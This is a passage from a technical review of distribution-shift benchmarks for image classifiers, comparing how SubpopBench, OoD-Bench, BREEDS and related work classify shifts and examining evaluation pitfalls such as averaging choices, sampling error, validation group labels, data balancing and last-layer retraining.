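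The first term is the evidence from the core features, which they assume is the same in training and test data. The second is the evidence that the attribute adds, and the third is how common the class is. Four basic shifts follow from changes in the last two terms:

- *Spurious correlation*: an attribute is much more common with one class than overall in training, but not at test.
- *Attribute imbalance*: one attribute value is much rarer than another in training, but not at test.
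- *Class imbalance*: one class is much rarer than another in training, but not at test.
- *Attribute generalisation*: an attribute value that never occurs in training appears at test.

Each of the four invented training sets below has 2,000 images and isolates one shift. The test set always has four equal groups. The examples use $P(a \mid y)/P(a)$ as the attribute term to keep the arithmetic simple.

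| | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 950 | 950 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Cows on sand | 50 | 50 | 950 | 0 |
| Camels on grass | 50 | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Camels on sand | 950 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Attribute term for "cow" on grass | 1.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribute term for "cow" on sand | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Class term for "cow" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

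In the first set, 95% of cows but 50% of all animals stand on grass, so an animal on grass is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, times as likely to be a cow as an animal picked at random from the set.

The second column shows a gap in the theory. Yang and colleagues derive from their formula that attribute imbalance lowers a model's confidence on images with the rare attribute. But if sand is equally rare in images of cows and camels, it carries no information about the class, so the attribute term is 1. Any harm must come from having few training images with sand, which the formula doesn't represent.

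The definition of spurious correlation has a similar limit. If the core features fully determine the class, knowing the class adds no information, and the attribute term is 1 no matter how strong the correlation is. Taken literally, the definition fits Coloured MNIST better than Waterbirds, because label noise in Coloured MNIST leaves the class uncertain. It applies to Waterbirds only if $x_{\text{core}}$ means the evidence that a network has extracted from the bird.

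Real datasets usually mix several shifts. To measure the strength of a spurious correlation, Yang and colleagues use the mutual information $I$ between attribute $A$ and class $Y$, divided by their average entropy $H$:

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}$$

This is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For imbalance they divide the entropy by its maximum, so that 1 means perfectly balanced. Applying these formulas to the training groups listed earlier gives these values:

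| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Link between attribute and class | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Balance of attribute | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Balance of classes | 0.78 | 0.61 |

SubpopBench lists both Waterbirds and CelebA under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but the correlation is far stronger in Waterbirds and the classes are less balanced in CelebA.

### Where methods gained over ordinary training

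SubpopBench has 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on them and trained more than 10,000 models. For each method, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, then ran the best setting three times.

Their main results are for the setting where neither the training nor the validation data have attribute labels. Methods that normally balance groups, such as GroupDRO, then balance classes instead. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of ERM with that of the best of the 16 other methods reported for this setting. SC, AI, CI and AG stand for the four shifts in the order above.

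| Dataset | Content | Shifts | ERM | Best other method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | AI, CI | 41.7% | 75.8% | 34.1 |
| Waterbirds | Pasted birds | SC, AI, CI | 69.1% | 89.0% | 19.9 |
| CelebA | Portraits | SC, CI | 57.6% | 74.1% | 16.5 |
| CXRMultisite | Chest X-rays | SC, AI, CI | 50.1% | 61.8% | 11.7 |
| Living17 | Animals | AG | 27.7% | 33.1% | 5.4 |
| CivilComments | Online comments | AI, CI | 63.2% | 68.6% | 5.4 |
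| MIMICNotes | Clinical notes | CI | 80.4% | 84.0% | 3.6 |
| MetaShift | Cats and dogs | SC | 82.1% | 85.1% | 3.0 |
| NICO++ | Objects in contexts | AI, CI, AG | 35.0% | 38.0% | 3.0 |
| ImageNetBG | Objects on changed backgrounds | AG | 76.8% | 78.2% | 1.4 |
| MultiNLI | Pairs of sentences | AI | 66.4% | 66.8% | 0.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | AI | 68.6% | 68.7% | 0.1 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods reliably help with spurious correlation and class imbalance, help little with attribute imbalance, and don't help with attribute generalisation. The conclusion about spurious correlation is less certain than it sounds, because all four gains above 10 points are on datasets that also have class imbalance, and many of these methods balance classes in this setting. On MetaShift, the only dataset with a spurious correlation alone, the best method gained three points.

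The setting also partly explains the failure on attribute generalisation. The classes in Living17 and ImageNetBG are already equal in size and neither dataset has attribute labels, so there is nothing to rebalance. Three methods that reweight classes got exactly the same scores as ERM on both. NICO++ is better evidence of a real failure, because it has unequal classes and only two of the 16 methods beat ERM on it.

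DFR scores 89.0% on Waterbirds, 11.5 points above the next best method, perhaps partly because it usually retrains its last layer on balanced validation images.

A further experiment divided each network into a feature extractor and a final classifier. Yang and colleagues trained one part with balanced data while training the other as usual, and averaged the change in worst-group accuracy by type of shift:

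| Part trained with balanced data | SC | AI | CI | AG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlation and class imbalance, ERM seems to learn usable features but weight them badly. For attribute imbalance, only balancing the feature extractor helped, and only slightly. This fits the arithmetic in the cow-and-camel table, where a rare attribute leaves the network few examples to learn features from but doesn't bias the prediction.

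SubpopBench also offers a partial remedy for missing attribute labels, which is to stop training when accuracy on the worst class peaks. On six datasets, this left worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below what the best possible stopping point would have given, compared with 15.0 points below when training stopped at peak overall accuracy. However, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their predictions for some class were wrong. A model that finds more of the sick patients in a rare group may also raise more false alarms.

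### Diversity shift and correlation shift

SubpopBench needs named attributes to define most of its shifts. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead measures the difference between training and test data using features that a network learns by itself. It distinguishes *diversity shift*, in which some features occur in only one of the two, from *correlation shift*, in which features occur in both but predict the class differently.

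Let $p$ be the training distribution, $q$ the test distribution and $z$ the features that don't define the class. $S$ contains the values of $z$ that occur in only one distribution, and $T$ those that occur in both. The two shifts are

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Both range from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either dataset.

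The estimation has four steps:

1. Train a network to tell from an image and its label whether the image comes from the training or the test data. Sample the classes equally, so that class imbalance doesn't count as a difference.
2. Take eight features from this network for each image.
3. Estimate how densely the images of each dataset, and of each class, are spread over the feature space.
4. Sort points in this space into $S$ or $T$ by whether both densities are above a small threshold, then approximate the integrals with 10,000 random points.

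Correlation shift is easy to calculate for Coloured MNIST, so the dataset can be used to check the estimates of Ye and colleagues. With a single training environment in which 10% of the colours disagree with the label, and a test environment in which 90% do, the calculated shift is 0.8, and they estimated 0.67. For test rates of 70%, 50% and 30%, the calculated values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and their estimates were 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. The estimates are in the right order but 10 to 20% too low.

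| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home (objects in four styles) | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a re-creation of ImageNet's test set) | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 |

The CelebA and NICO figures apply only to Ye and colleagues' own splits. Their CelebA training data have equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, and the correlation between hair color and gender has a strength of 96% in one environment and 92% in the other. Non-blond women are therefore a minority group, unlike in the usual version. Their NICO task is to tell animals from vehicles in four shared contexts. In the first training environment, 400 of the 410 images in each context show one class, such as animals in forests or vehicles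 on snow, and the test set largely reverses this pattern.

Some of the estimates are hard to trust. For Camelyon17, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07 ± 0.80, although the maximum is 1. The estimate of 0.49 for ImageNet-V2 is surprising for a dataset meant to match ImageNet, and Ye and colleagues take it as a sign of differences that people can't see. But part of it may be noise, because ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class, too few to estimate densities well in eight dimensions.

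A correlation shift of zero doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Only features in $T$ count towards it, so the definitions imply that $D_{\text{cor}}$ can't exceed $1 - D_{\text{div}}$. Terra Incognita has a diversity shift of 0.92, so its correlation shift could be at most 0.08, whatever the network had learned about backgrounds.

### Methods that do well on only one kind

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other methods on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. A method gets one point for each dataset on which its accuracy is above ERM's margin of error and loses one for each on which it is below. No method had a positive total on both kinds. These five had a positive total on one:

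| Method | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| RSC (representation self-challenging) | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet (style-agnostic network) | +1 | −2 |
| VREx (variance risk extrapolation) | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 |

The pattern depends on a few close results. VREx and GroupDRO scored their points for correlation shift only on Coloured MNIST, and neither differed clearly from ERM on CelebA or NICO. RSC, supposedly weak on correlation shift, had the highest accuracy on NICO. Ye and colleagues caution that the totals don't prove that one method is better than another, and that it is unclear whether results agree within each kind of shift.

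The team also chose the final models differently for the two kinds of dataset, using test-environment images for Coloured MNIST and CelebA but held-out training images for three of the four diversity-shift datasets. The DomainBed results showed that this choice alone can move IRM's accuracy on Coloured MNIST from 10% to 58%.

*Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) reports that its method outperforms those in OoD-Bench on both kinds of shift, by more than 20% on NICO and around 10% on PACS. The method builds on a large pretrained vision-language model, whereas OoD-Bench trained its networks for NICO from scratch because NICO's classes overlap with ImageNet's. Pretraining may therefore account for much of the difference on NICO.

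### New subclasses without a spurious attribute

A classifier can fail on an unfamiliar group without using any shortcut. If its training photographs of dogs show only poodles and terriers, it may not recognise a Dalmatian. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) builds a suite to test for this problem from ImageNet's existing labels. It merges related classes into superclasses such as "bear" or "fence", then randomly assigns half of each superclass's subclasses to training and the other half to testing.

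ImageNet comes with a hierarchy from WordNet, a database of word meanings, but its groupings don't always make visual sense. It files umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", for example. Santurkar and colleagues removed such groupings, put categories of similar breadth at the same level, and gave each category a single parent. They then made four tasks:

| Task | Superclasses | Subclasses in each |
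|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 |

People were tested to check that the tasks are solvable. They saw training images grouped into two unnamed superclasses, then sorted images of new subclasses into the same two groups. Their accuracy was only slightly lower than on familiar subclasses. On the full tasks, networks trained with ERM lost more than 30 points of accuracy in most cases. On the two-superclass version, the best network did better than people on familiar subclasses but worse on new ones.

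Networks that were more accurate on familiar subclasses also kept a larger share of their accuracy on new ones. Training with random noise, restyled images or adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors) improved that share by a few percentage points at most. Retraining the last layer on images of the new subclasses helped considerably, so the existing features were partly suitable for them, but accuracy remained below that of networks trained on those subclasses from the start.

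BREEDS is a useful comparison for shortcut datasets because it shows how much accuracy a network can lose without a misleading cue. It doesn't remove such cues entirely, since if polar bears are in the test half, for instance, the background changes along with the animal. Pretraining on all of ImageNet also exposes a network to the test subclasses, which would make the test easier.

### Changing the frequencies of attributes

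Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, treat the class label as one attribute among many. They assume that each combination of attributes produces the same kinds of image in training and test data, and that only the frequencies of the combinations change:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x, y^{1:K}) = p_{\text{train}}(y^{1:K})\; p(x \mid y^{1:K})$$

Here $y^{1:K}$ stands for all $K$ attributes, including the label. The test set contains every combination of attribute values equally often. In the training set, attributes can be correlated (*spurious correlation*), or some values can be rare (*low-data drift*) or missing (*unseen data shift*).

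The team compared 19 methods on six image datasets and trained more than 85,000 models. Four of the datasets show simple shapes, toys or other objects under controlled conditions, and the other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam. The team chose which combinations to include, so they could create all three shifts from the same dataset and separate the type of shift from the subject of the pictures.

The best method depended on the shift. CycleGAN, a network that learns to turn an image with one attribute value into a similar image with another, did best under spurious correlation. Pretraining on ImageNet did best under low-data drift and was among the best under unseen data shift, though it often didn't help on Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Methods designed to learn features that stay the same across environments rarely did much better than ordinary image augmentation.

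These gains aren't comparable with SubpopBench's, because Wiles and colleagues already sampled rare combinations more often when training their baseline networks. In SubpopBench, the benefit of such rebalancing counts as a gain over ERM.

The choice of attributes also mattered. On dSprites, a dataset of coloured shapes, every method perfectly identified the colour of unfamiliar shapes, but not the shape of objects in unfamiliar colours. Both tasks involved the same type of shift, so a label such as "unseen data shift" is a poor guide to difficulty unless the attribute and the task are also given.

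### Datasets that the schemes classify differently

The four invented cow-and-camel datasets show where the schemes disagree:

| Training data | SubpopBench | OoD-Bench | Wiles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background predicts the animal | Spurious correlation | Correlation shift of 0.45 | Spurious correlation |
| Sand is rare for both animals | Attribute imbalance | No shift | Low-data drift |
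| Camels are rare | Class imbalance | No shift | Low-data drift of the label |
| No animal stands on sand | Attribute generalisation | Diversity shift of 0.25 | Not covered |

OoD-Bench measures no shift in the second dataset because sand occurs in both training and test data and predicts neither animal. Under its formula, a few training pictures on sand are enough to turn a diversity shift into no shift. Wiles and colleagues exclude the last dataset because they require at least two values of the attribute in training. A network trained only on pictures with grass cannot learn that backgrounds vary.

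BREEDS doesn't fit well into any of the schemes. SubpopBench includes Living-17, a BREEDS dataset, under attribute generalisation, which treats the subclass as an attribute. But a Dalmatian's shape is part of what makes it recognisable as a dog, so the assumption that core features stay the same doesn't hold for this dataset.

Among real datasets, CelebA has been classified in several ways. SubpopBench lists it under spurious correlation and class imbalance but not attribute imbalance, whereas *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) describes it as a dataset for studying attribute imbalance. Its training set is 58% women, so gender is nearly balanced overall, and it is very unbalanced only among blond people. OoD-Bench classifies NICO as correlation shift, while SubpopBench lists its successor, NICO++, under every type of shift except spurious correlation.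 This difference comes mostly from how researchers split the photographs.

OoD-Bench's two types of shift are still used outside computer vision. *Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) adopts them for tabular data but tests only diversity shift.

### Attempts to merge the types

Some recent work treats the types as versions of the same problem. Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, predicts that a spurious correlation of strength $\alpha$ lowers worst-group accuracy as much as an imbalance between subpopulations with the ratio

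$$r \approx \frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is the correlation coefficient, this matches simple counting. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that the correlation is $2\rho - 1$ in a mixture where the attribute agrees with a balanced label in a share $\rho$ of cases and disagrees in the rest. At $\rho = 0.95$, the correlation is 0.9 and the ratio of agreeing to disagreeing cases is 19, the same as the ratio of 950 to 50 in the cow-and-camel table. The paper also proves that the difference in loss between the two subpopulations can't shrink as $\rho$ rises.

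The first three invented datasets all have this ratio and differ only in which two groups are small. A method that uses group labels to balance the groups would treat all three alike. Mehta reports that the predicted equivalences held to within 3% worst-group accuracy on six datasets, and suggests that methods for one problem could transfer to another. But a method may not work equally well on two problems that reduce accuracy by the same amount. In SubpopBench, retraining the final classifier helped greatly with spurious correlation but did not help with attribute imbalance.

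*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) keeps the types but describes them with the same few numbers. With two classes and one attribute, three are enough. For the invented datasets, they are the share of cows among all animals, of cows on grass among cows, and of camels on sand among camels:

| Type | Cows | Cows on grass | Camels on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
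| Attribute imbalance | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Class imbalance | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attribute generalisation | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Mixed cases such as Waterbirds then need no special category. The model also quantifies how easily a classifier can recognise each attribute, which SubpopBench's measures do not. That matters for cases like SpurBreast, where four attributes were perfectly correlated with the label but only one made the network fail. However, the model assumes a core feature that always agrees with the label, so it doesn't cover the label noise in Coloured MNIST.

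Some evidence suggests that spurious correlation still deserves its own category. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests algorithms that predict how accurate a model will be on new data. The algorithms failed on subpopulation-shift datasets with strong spurious correlations, but worked when the subpopulations were the seven object categories of PACS. There, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.64 to 0.79. PACS lacks a strong spurious correlation, but it also differs from the other datasets in other ways, so varying the strength of the spurious correlation within one dataset would better test whether it caused the failures.

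## How scores are computed and what changes them

Published worst-group accuracies for ordinary training (ERM) on Waterbirds differ by more than 20 points. Sagawa and colleagues reported 63.7%. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reported 74.9%, and Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, reported 85.5%. On CelebA, they reported 47.8%, 46.9% and 79.7%, in that order. All three teams started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so most of the difference must come from how they tuned it and chose the final model.

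### Two ways to average

Papers usually report an average accuracy next to the worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, this is often the average weighted by training shares that Sagawa and colleagues used, known as the *adjusted average*. Joshi and colleagues define it as

$$\text{adjusted average} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g^{\text{train}}}{n^{\text{train}}}\,\text{acc}_g$$

where $\text{acc}_g$ is the test accuracy on group $g$ and $n_g^{\text{train}}$ is the number of its training images. The plain average weights the groups by their shares of the test set instead. The table applies both to two invented classifiers, using the real group sizes of Waterbirds.

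| Group | Share of training set | Share of test set | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 38.9% | 99.5% | 94% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 38.9% | 80% | 92% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 11.1% | 65% | 91% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 11.1% | 96% | 93% |
| **Plain average** | | | **87.7%** | **92.8%** |
| **Adjusted average** | | | **97.6%** | **93.7%** |

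Classifier B is five points ahead on the plain average but four points behind on the adjusted average, which estimates accuracy for a user whose birds appear in their usual habitats as often as those in the training set.

The choice of average also affects how much a group-robustness method appears to reduce accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues use the adjusted average, which their method lowers from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds. On the balanced test set, the drop could be smaller, or accuracy could rise, as it does for classifier B.

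### Sampling error in the worst group

A test group is a sample, so its measured accuracy varies by chance. For a group of $n$ images and a true accuracy $p$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and about 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. Garg and colleagues use this margin to decide when a drop in accuracy is large enough to stop adding branches to their classifier. At a true accuracy of 90%, the values are:

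| Group | Images | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land, test set | 642 | 1.2 points | ±2.3 points |
| Blond men in CelebA, test set | about 180 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| Waterbirds on land, validation set | 133 | 2.6 points | ±5.1 points |
| One group in UrbanCars, test set | 125 | 2.7 points | ±5.3 points |

If two methods were tested on separate samples, the margin for the difference between them would be 1.4 times the margin for one method, or 3.3 points for waterbirds on land. Methods usually share a test set, which allows a more precise comparison based on the images that only one of them gets right. Suppose only the first method is right on 30 images and only the second is right on 17. The difference is 13 images, or 2.0 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{30+17}/642$, or 1.1 points. This calculation requires each method's predictions for each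 image, which a table of accuracies copied from earlier papers doesn't provide.

Taking the minimum over groups biases the score downward. If a classifier has a true accuracy of 90% on all eight groups of UrbanCars, some groups will score below 90% by chance, and the lowest will average about 86%. There is almost no bias when one group is far below the rest, because the same group comes last every time. Worst-group accuracy therefore slightly understates the advantage of a method that equalizes accuracy across groups, especially when there are many small groups.

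The "±" in published tables often measures variation between runs and leaves out the sampling error from a limited test set. Kirichenko and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% ± 0.2 for their method on Waterbirds, where 0.2 is the standard deviation over five runs, all tested on the same images. If the worst group is one of the two waterbird groups, the sampling error is about 1.0 point, five times the printed figure.

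### Group labels in the validation set

Some methods train without group labels but still use them for tuning. Researchers train many versions of a model with different hyperparameters, then keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Calculating that accuracy requires a group label for each validation image.

Idrissi and colleagues measured how much this matters by using average validation accuracy to choose models instead. The figures below are worst-group accuracies averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. The last column is the first column minus the drop they report.

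| Method | Group labels in training | Tuned with group labels | Tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Equal sampling of classes | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Equal sampling of groups | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Equal-sized groups | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Every method lost at least ten points. JTT, which is designed for training sets without group labels, fell below ERM when the validation set had no group labels either. ERM tuned with group labels also beat GroupDRO tuned without them, so Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. That comparison is somewhat artificial, because anyone who has group labels for the training images can set some of those images aside for validation.

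Average validation accuracy is a poor guide when the rare group is tiny. Blond men make up 0.9% of the images in CelebA's training set. If the validation set has similar proportions, a model that gets all of them wrong loses less than one percentage point of average accuracy. Average accuracy is more informative on Waterbirds' balanced validation set, where waterbirds on land make up 11% of the images. Relying on it may therefore do less harm there, but the combined figures don't give separate results for each dataset.

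Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argue that tuning on group labels should count as using test information, at least for methods that claim not to need such labels. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that the labels are available and conclude that people who have them should use them to train a better model, not just to choose one. Both positions are reasonable, but they apply to different users. The scores in the last column are the relevant ones for someone who doesn't know which shortcut a model might learn and so has no groups to label.

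One partial substitute is SubpopBench's rule of selecting models by worst-class accuracy, which recovers much of the loss. Another, used by Garg and colleagues, is the lowest accuracy among groups formed by their own classifier. Tuning still has a large effect within a sensible range of settings. Joshi and colleagues found that a bad choice of settings could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70%.

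### Balancing the data

Idrissi and colleagues noticed that the usual benchmarks have very unequal groups, and most of them have unequal classes as well. They tested whether correcting these proportions was enough, using four simple methods:

- *SUBY* discards images until all classes are as small as the smallest class.
- *SUBG*, also tested on UrbanCars, does the same for groups.
- *RWY* keeps all the images but samples the classes equally often.
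- *RWG* keeps all the images but samples the groups equally often.

For each method and dataset, 50 random hyperparameter combinations were run five times each. Both the combination and the stopping point were chosen by worst-group validation accuracy. The results are worst-group test accuracies, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
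|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% ± 1.0 | 79.7% ± 3.7 |
| JTT | No | 85.6% ± 0.2 | 75.6% ± 7.7 |
| SUBY | No | 82.4% ± 1.7 | 79.9% ± 3.3 |
| RWY | No | 86.1% ± 0.7 | 82.9% ± 2.2 |
| RWG | Yes | 87.6% ± 1.6 | 84.3% ± 1.8 |
| SUBG | Yes | 89.1% ± 1.1 | 85.6% ± 2.3 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 87.1% ± 3.4 | 86.9% ± 1.1 |

On these two datasets, they found no statistically significant difference among the three methods with group labels, or among the four without. GroupDRO's lead over ERM was 27.7 points on Waterbirds and 41.1 on CelebA in the original experiments, but 1.6 and 7.2 points here, mainly because ERM did much better. Sagawa and colleagues had also selected models by worst-group validation accuracy, so using group labels for selection doesn't by itself explain ERM's improvement. The wider search probably contributed, since it also varied the learning rate and the number of images per training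 step.

SUBG's result is the most surprising because, on Waterbirds, it trains on only 224 images, 56 from each group, and discards the other 95% of the training set. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either the tasks are too easy or the methods that keep all the data use it poorly. A ResNet-50 could hardly learn to recognise birds from 224 images alone, so much of SUBG's success probably depends on what the network learned from ImageNet.

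Discarding images can change a classifier when resampling them does not. When a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly, unregularised logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Only the images nearest the boundary determine its position, so reweighting them does not move it, but removing some of them does. Deep networks behaved similarly. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, RWG lost 12 points on average over the four datasets, GroupDRO lost 10.3 and SUBG lost 1.5.

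Stopping early makes resampling more like discarding images. The best RWG model on Waterbirds trained for three epochs (passes through the data). If each epoch draws 4,795 images, it had trained on only about two thirds of the landbirds on land by then, but on each waterbird on land about 64 times.

Simple balancing did not match GroupDRO on every dataset. On MultiNLI, a text dataset in which the spurious attribute affects only a small part of the data, GroupDRO reached 78.0% and the best balancing method 69.6%. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is enough only when the spurious correlation dominates the dataset, as it does in Waterbirds.

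### Retraining only the last layer

A low worst-group score could mean that a network never learned to recognise the core feature, or that it learned to but gives the spurious attribute too much weight. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, was designed around the second possibility. It has four steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training set, without group labels.
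2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest. The frozen part turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers, or features, $\phi(x)$.
3. Draw the same number of validation images from each group. On Waterbirds this gives 133 per group, or 532 in total.
4. Train a new last layer on these images, repeat this with ten random draws, and average the resulting weights.

With two classes labelled $y_i = \pm 1$ and $m$ balanced images, the last step is a logistic regression:

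$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\left(1+e^{-y_i\,(w\cdot\phi(x_i)+b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$ pushes many weights to zero, so the new layer can drop features that don't help on balanced data. The penalty strength $\lambda$ is the only hyperparameter to tune.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The frozen layers were trained on the usual unbalanced data, so they must already have contained most of the information needed to recognise birds and hair colour.

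In a more direct test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks with ERM on versions of Waterbirds with different correlation strengths. They then tested each network on the usual composites and on the same kind of birds against plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracies.

| Training images | Birds on landscapes | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation strength 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
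| Correlation strength 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Correlation strength 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background could recognise birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. The network in the last row was trained on images without landscapes, so it couldn't have learned the correlation from them, yet it scored about the same on landscapes as the network trained at 95%. Unfamiliar, cluttered backgrounds can evidently lower accuracy as much as a learned shortcut does, which complicates the usual reading of a low Waterbirds score as evidence of a shortcut.

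All these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may not have learned their bird features from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks without pretraining on images that joined a simple digit, the spurious attribute, to a second, harder picture. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer recovered the core feature nearly as well as a network trained on that feature alone. At 100%, this still worked well when the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck from CIFAR-10. ERM can therefore fail to learn a core feature when the spurious attribute always matches the label and is much simpler than the core feature.

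Retraining one layer also has limits on ImageNet. When an image's shape suggested one class and its texture another, an ordinary ResNet-50 predicted the shape's class in 21.4% of cases. DFR with restyled images, which have misleading textures, raised this to 34.0%, while training the entire network on them raised it to 81.4%.

### Tuned ERM in DomainBed

The failure of DomainBed's methods on Coloured MNIST could be specific to that dataset and its label noise. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* also tests the methods on six datasets without deliberately flipped labels, including rotated digits, objects in several artistic styles and the camera-trap photographs of Terra Incognita. The table shows average accuracy over all seven datasets for four of the fourteen methods.

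| Basis for choosing the model | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 66.6% | 67.5% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
| A training environment left out of training | 63.2% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Images from the test environment | 68.7% | 69.2% | 66.9% | 67.9% |

Choosing a model using held-out training images assumes that the test images will be similar. Choosing one using a held-out training environment assumes that the training and test environments are drawn from the same population of environments. When choosing with test images, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only one check per hyperparameter setting, at the end of training.

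They conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point. That is true in the first and last rows, but in the middle row CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points, although they report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant. They explain that the scores are so close because many of the methods add a penalty to ERM that tuning can reduce to almost nothing.

Using test images raised ERM's average by 2.1 points, mostly because of gains on Terra Incognita (6.9 points) and Coloured MNIST (6.3 points). The gain on each of the other five datasets was 1.2 points or less. The choice of network affected scores more than the choice of method. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 improved ERM by an average of 5.3 points on the five non-digit datasets.

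DomainBed shows that comparisons need a well-tuned baseline, but it provides little evidence about Waterbirds or CelebA. Of its datasets, only Coloured MNIST has a constructed correlation between an attribute and the class, and DomainBed applies GroupDRO to environments instead of groups.

Test information can still leak in under a fixed rule. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers can choose the range of hyperparameters after seeing test results. They suggest using one setting for several test environments. On half of the contexts in NICO++, choosing by test accuracy gained 1.26 points with one test context and 0.72 with three. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a more basic problem. Measuring generalisation to an unseen environment requires looking at it, and researchers look at the same benchmarks repeatedly.

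### What pretraining contributes

ImageNet's classes include many kinds of birds and dogs, so a network pretrained on ImageNet can recognise much of the core feature of Waterbirds or Spawrious before it sees either dataset. Hair colour is not among those classes, so pretraining should help less on CelebA.

Yu and colleagues looked for this effect in domain generalisation datasets by comparing two ways of training. *Linear probing* trains only the last layer and relies heavily on the pretrained features, while *fine-tuning* changes the whole network. Fine-tuning should win if the new training images teach the network something useful for the test. These are the average accuracies on Office-Home, which has objects in four visual styles:

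| Network and pretraining on ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with class labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-50, without class labels (MoCo-v2) | 43.4% | 57.3% |
| Vision transformer, with class labels | 74.1% | 73.5% |
| Vision transformer, without class labels (MoCo-v3) | 61.0% | 68.0% |

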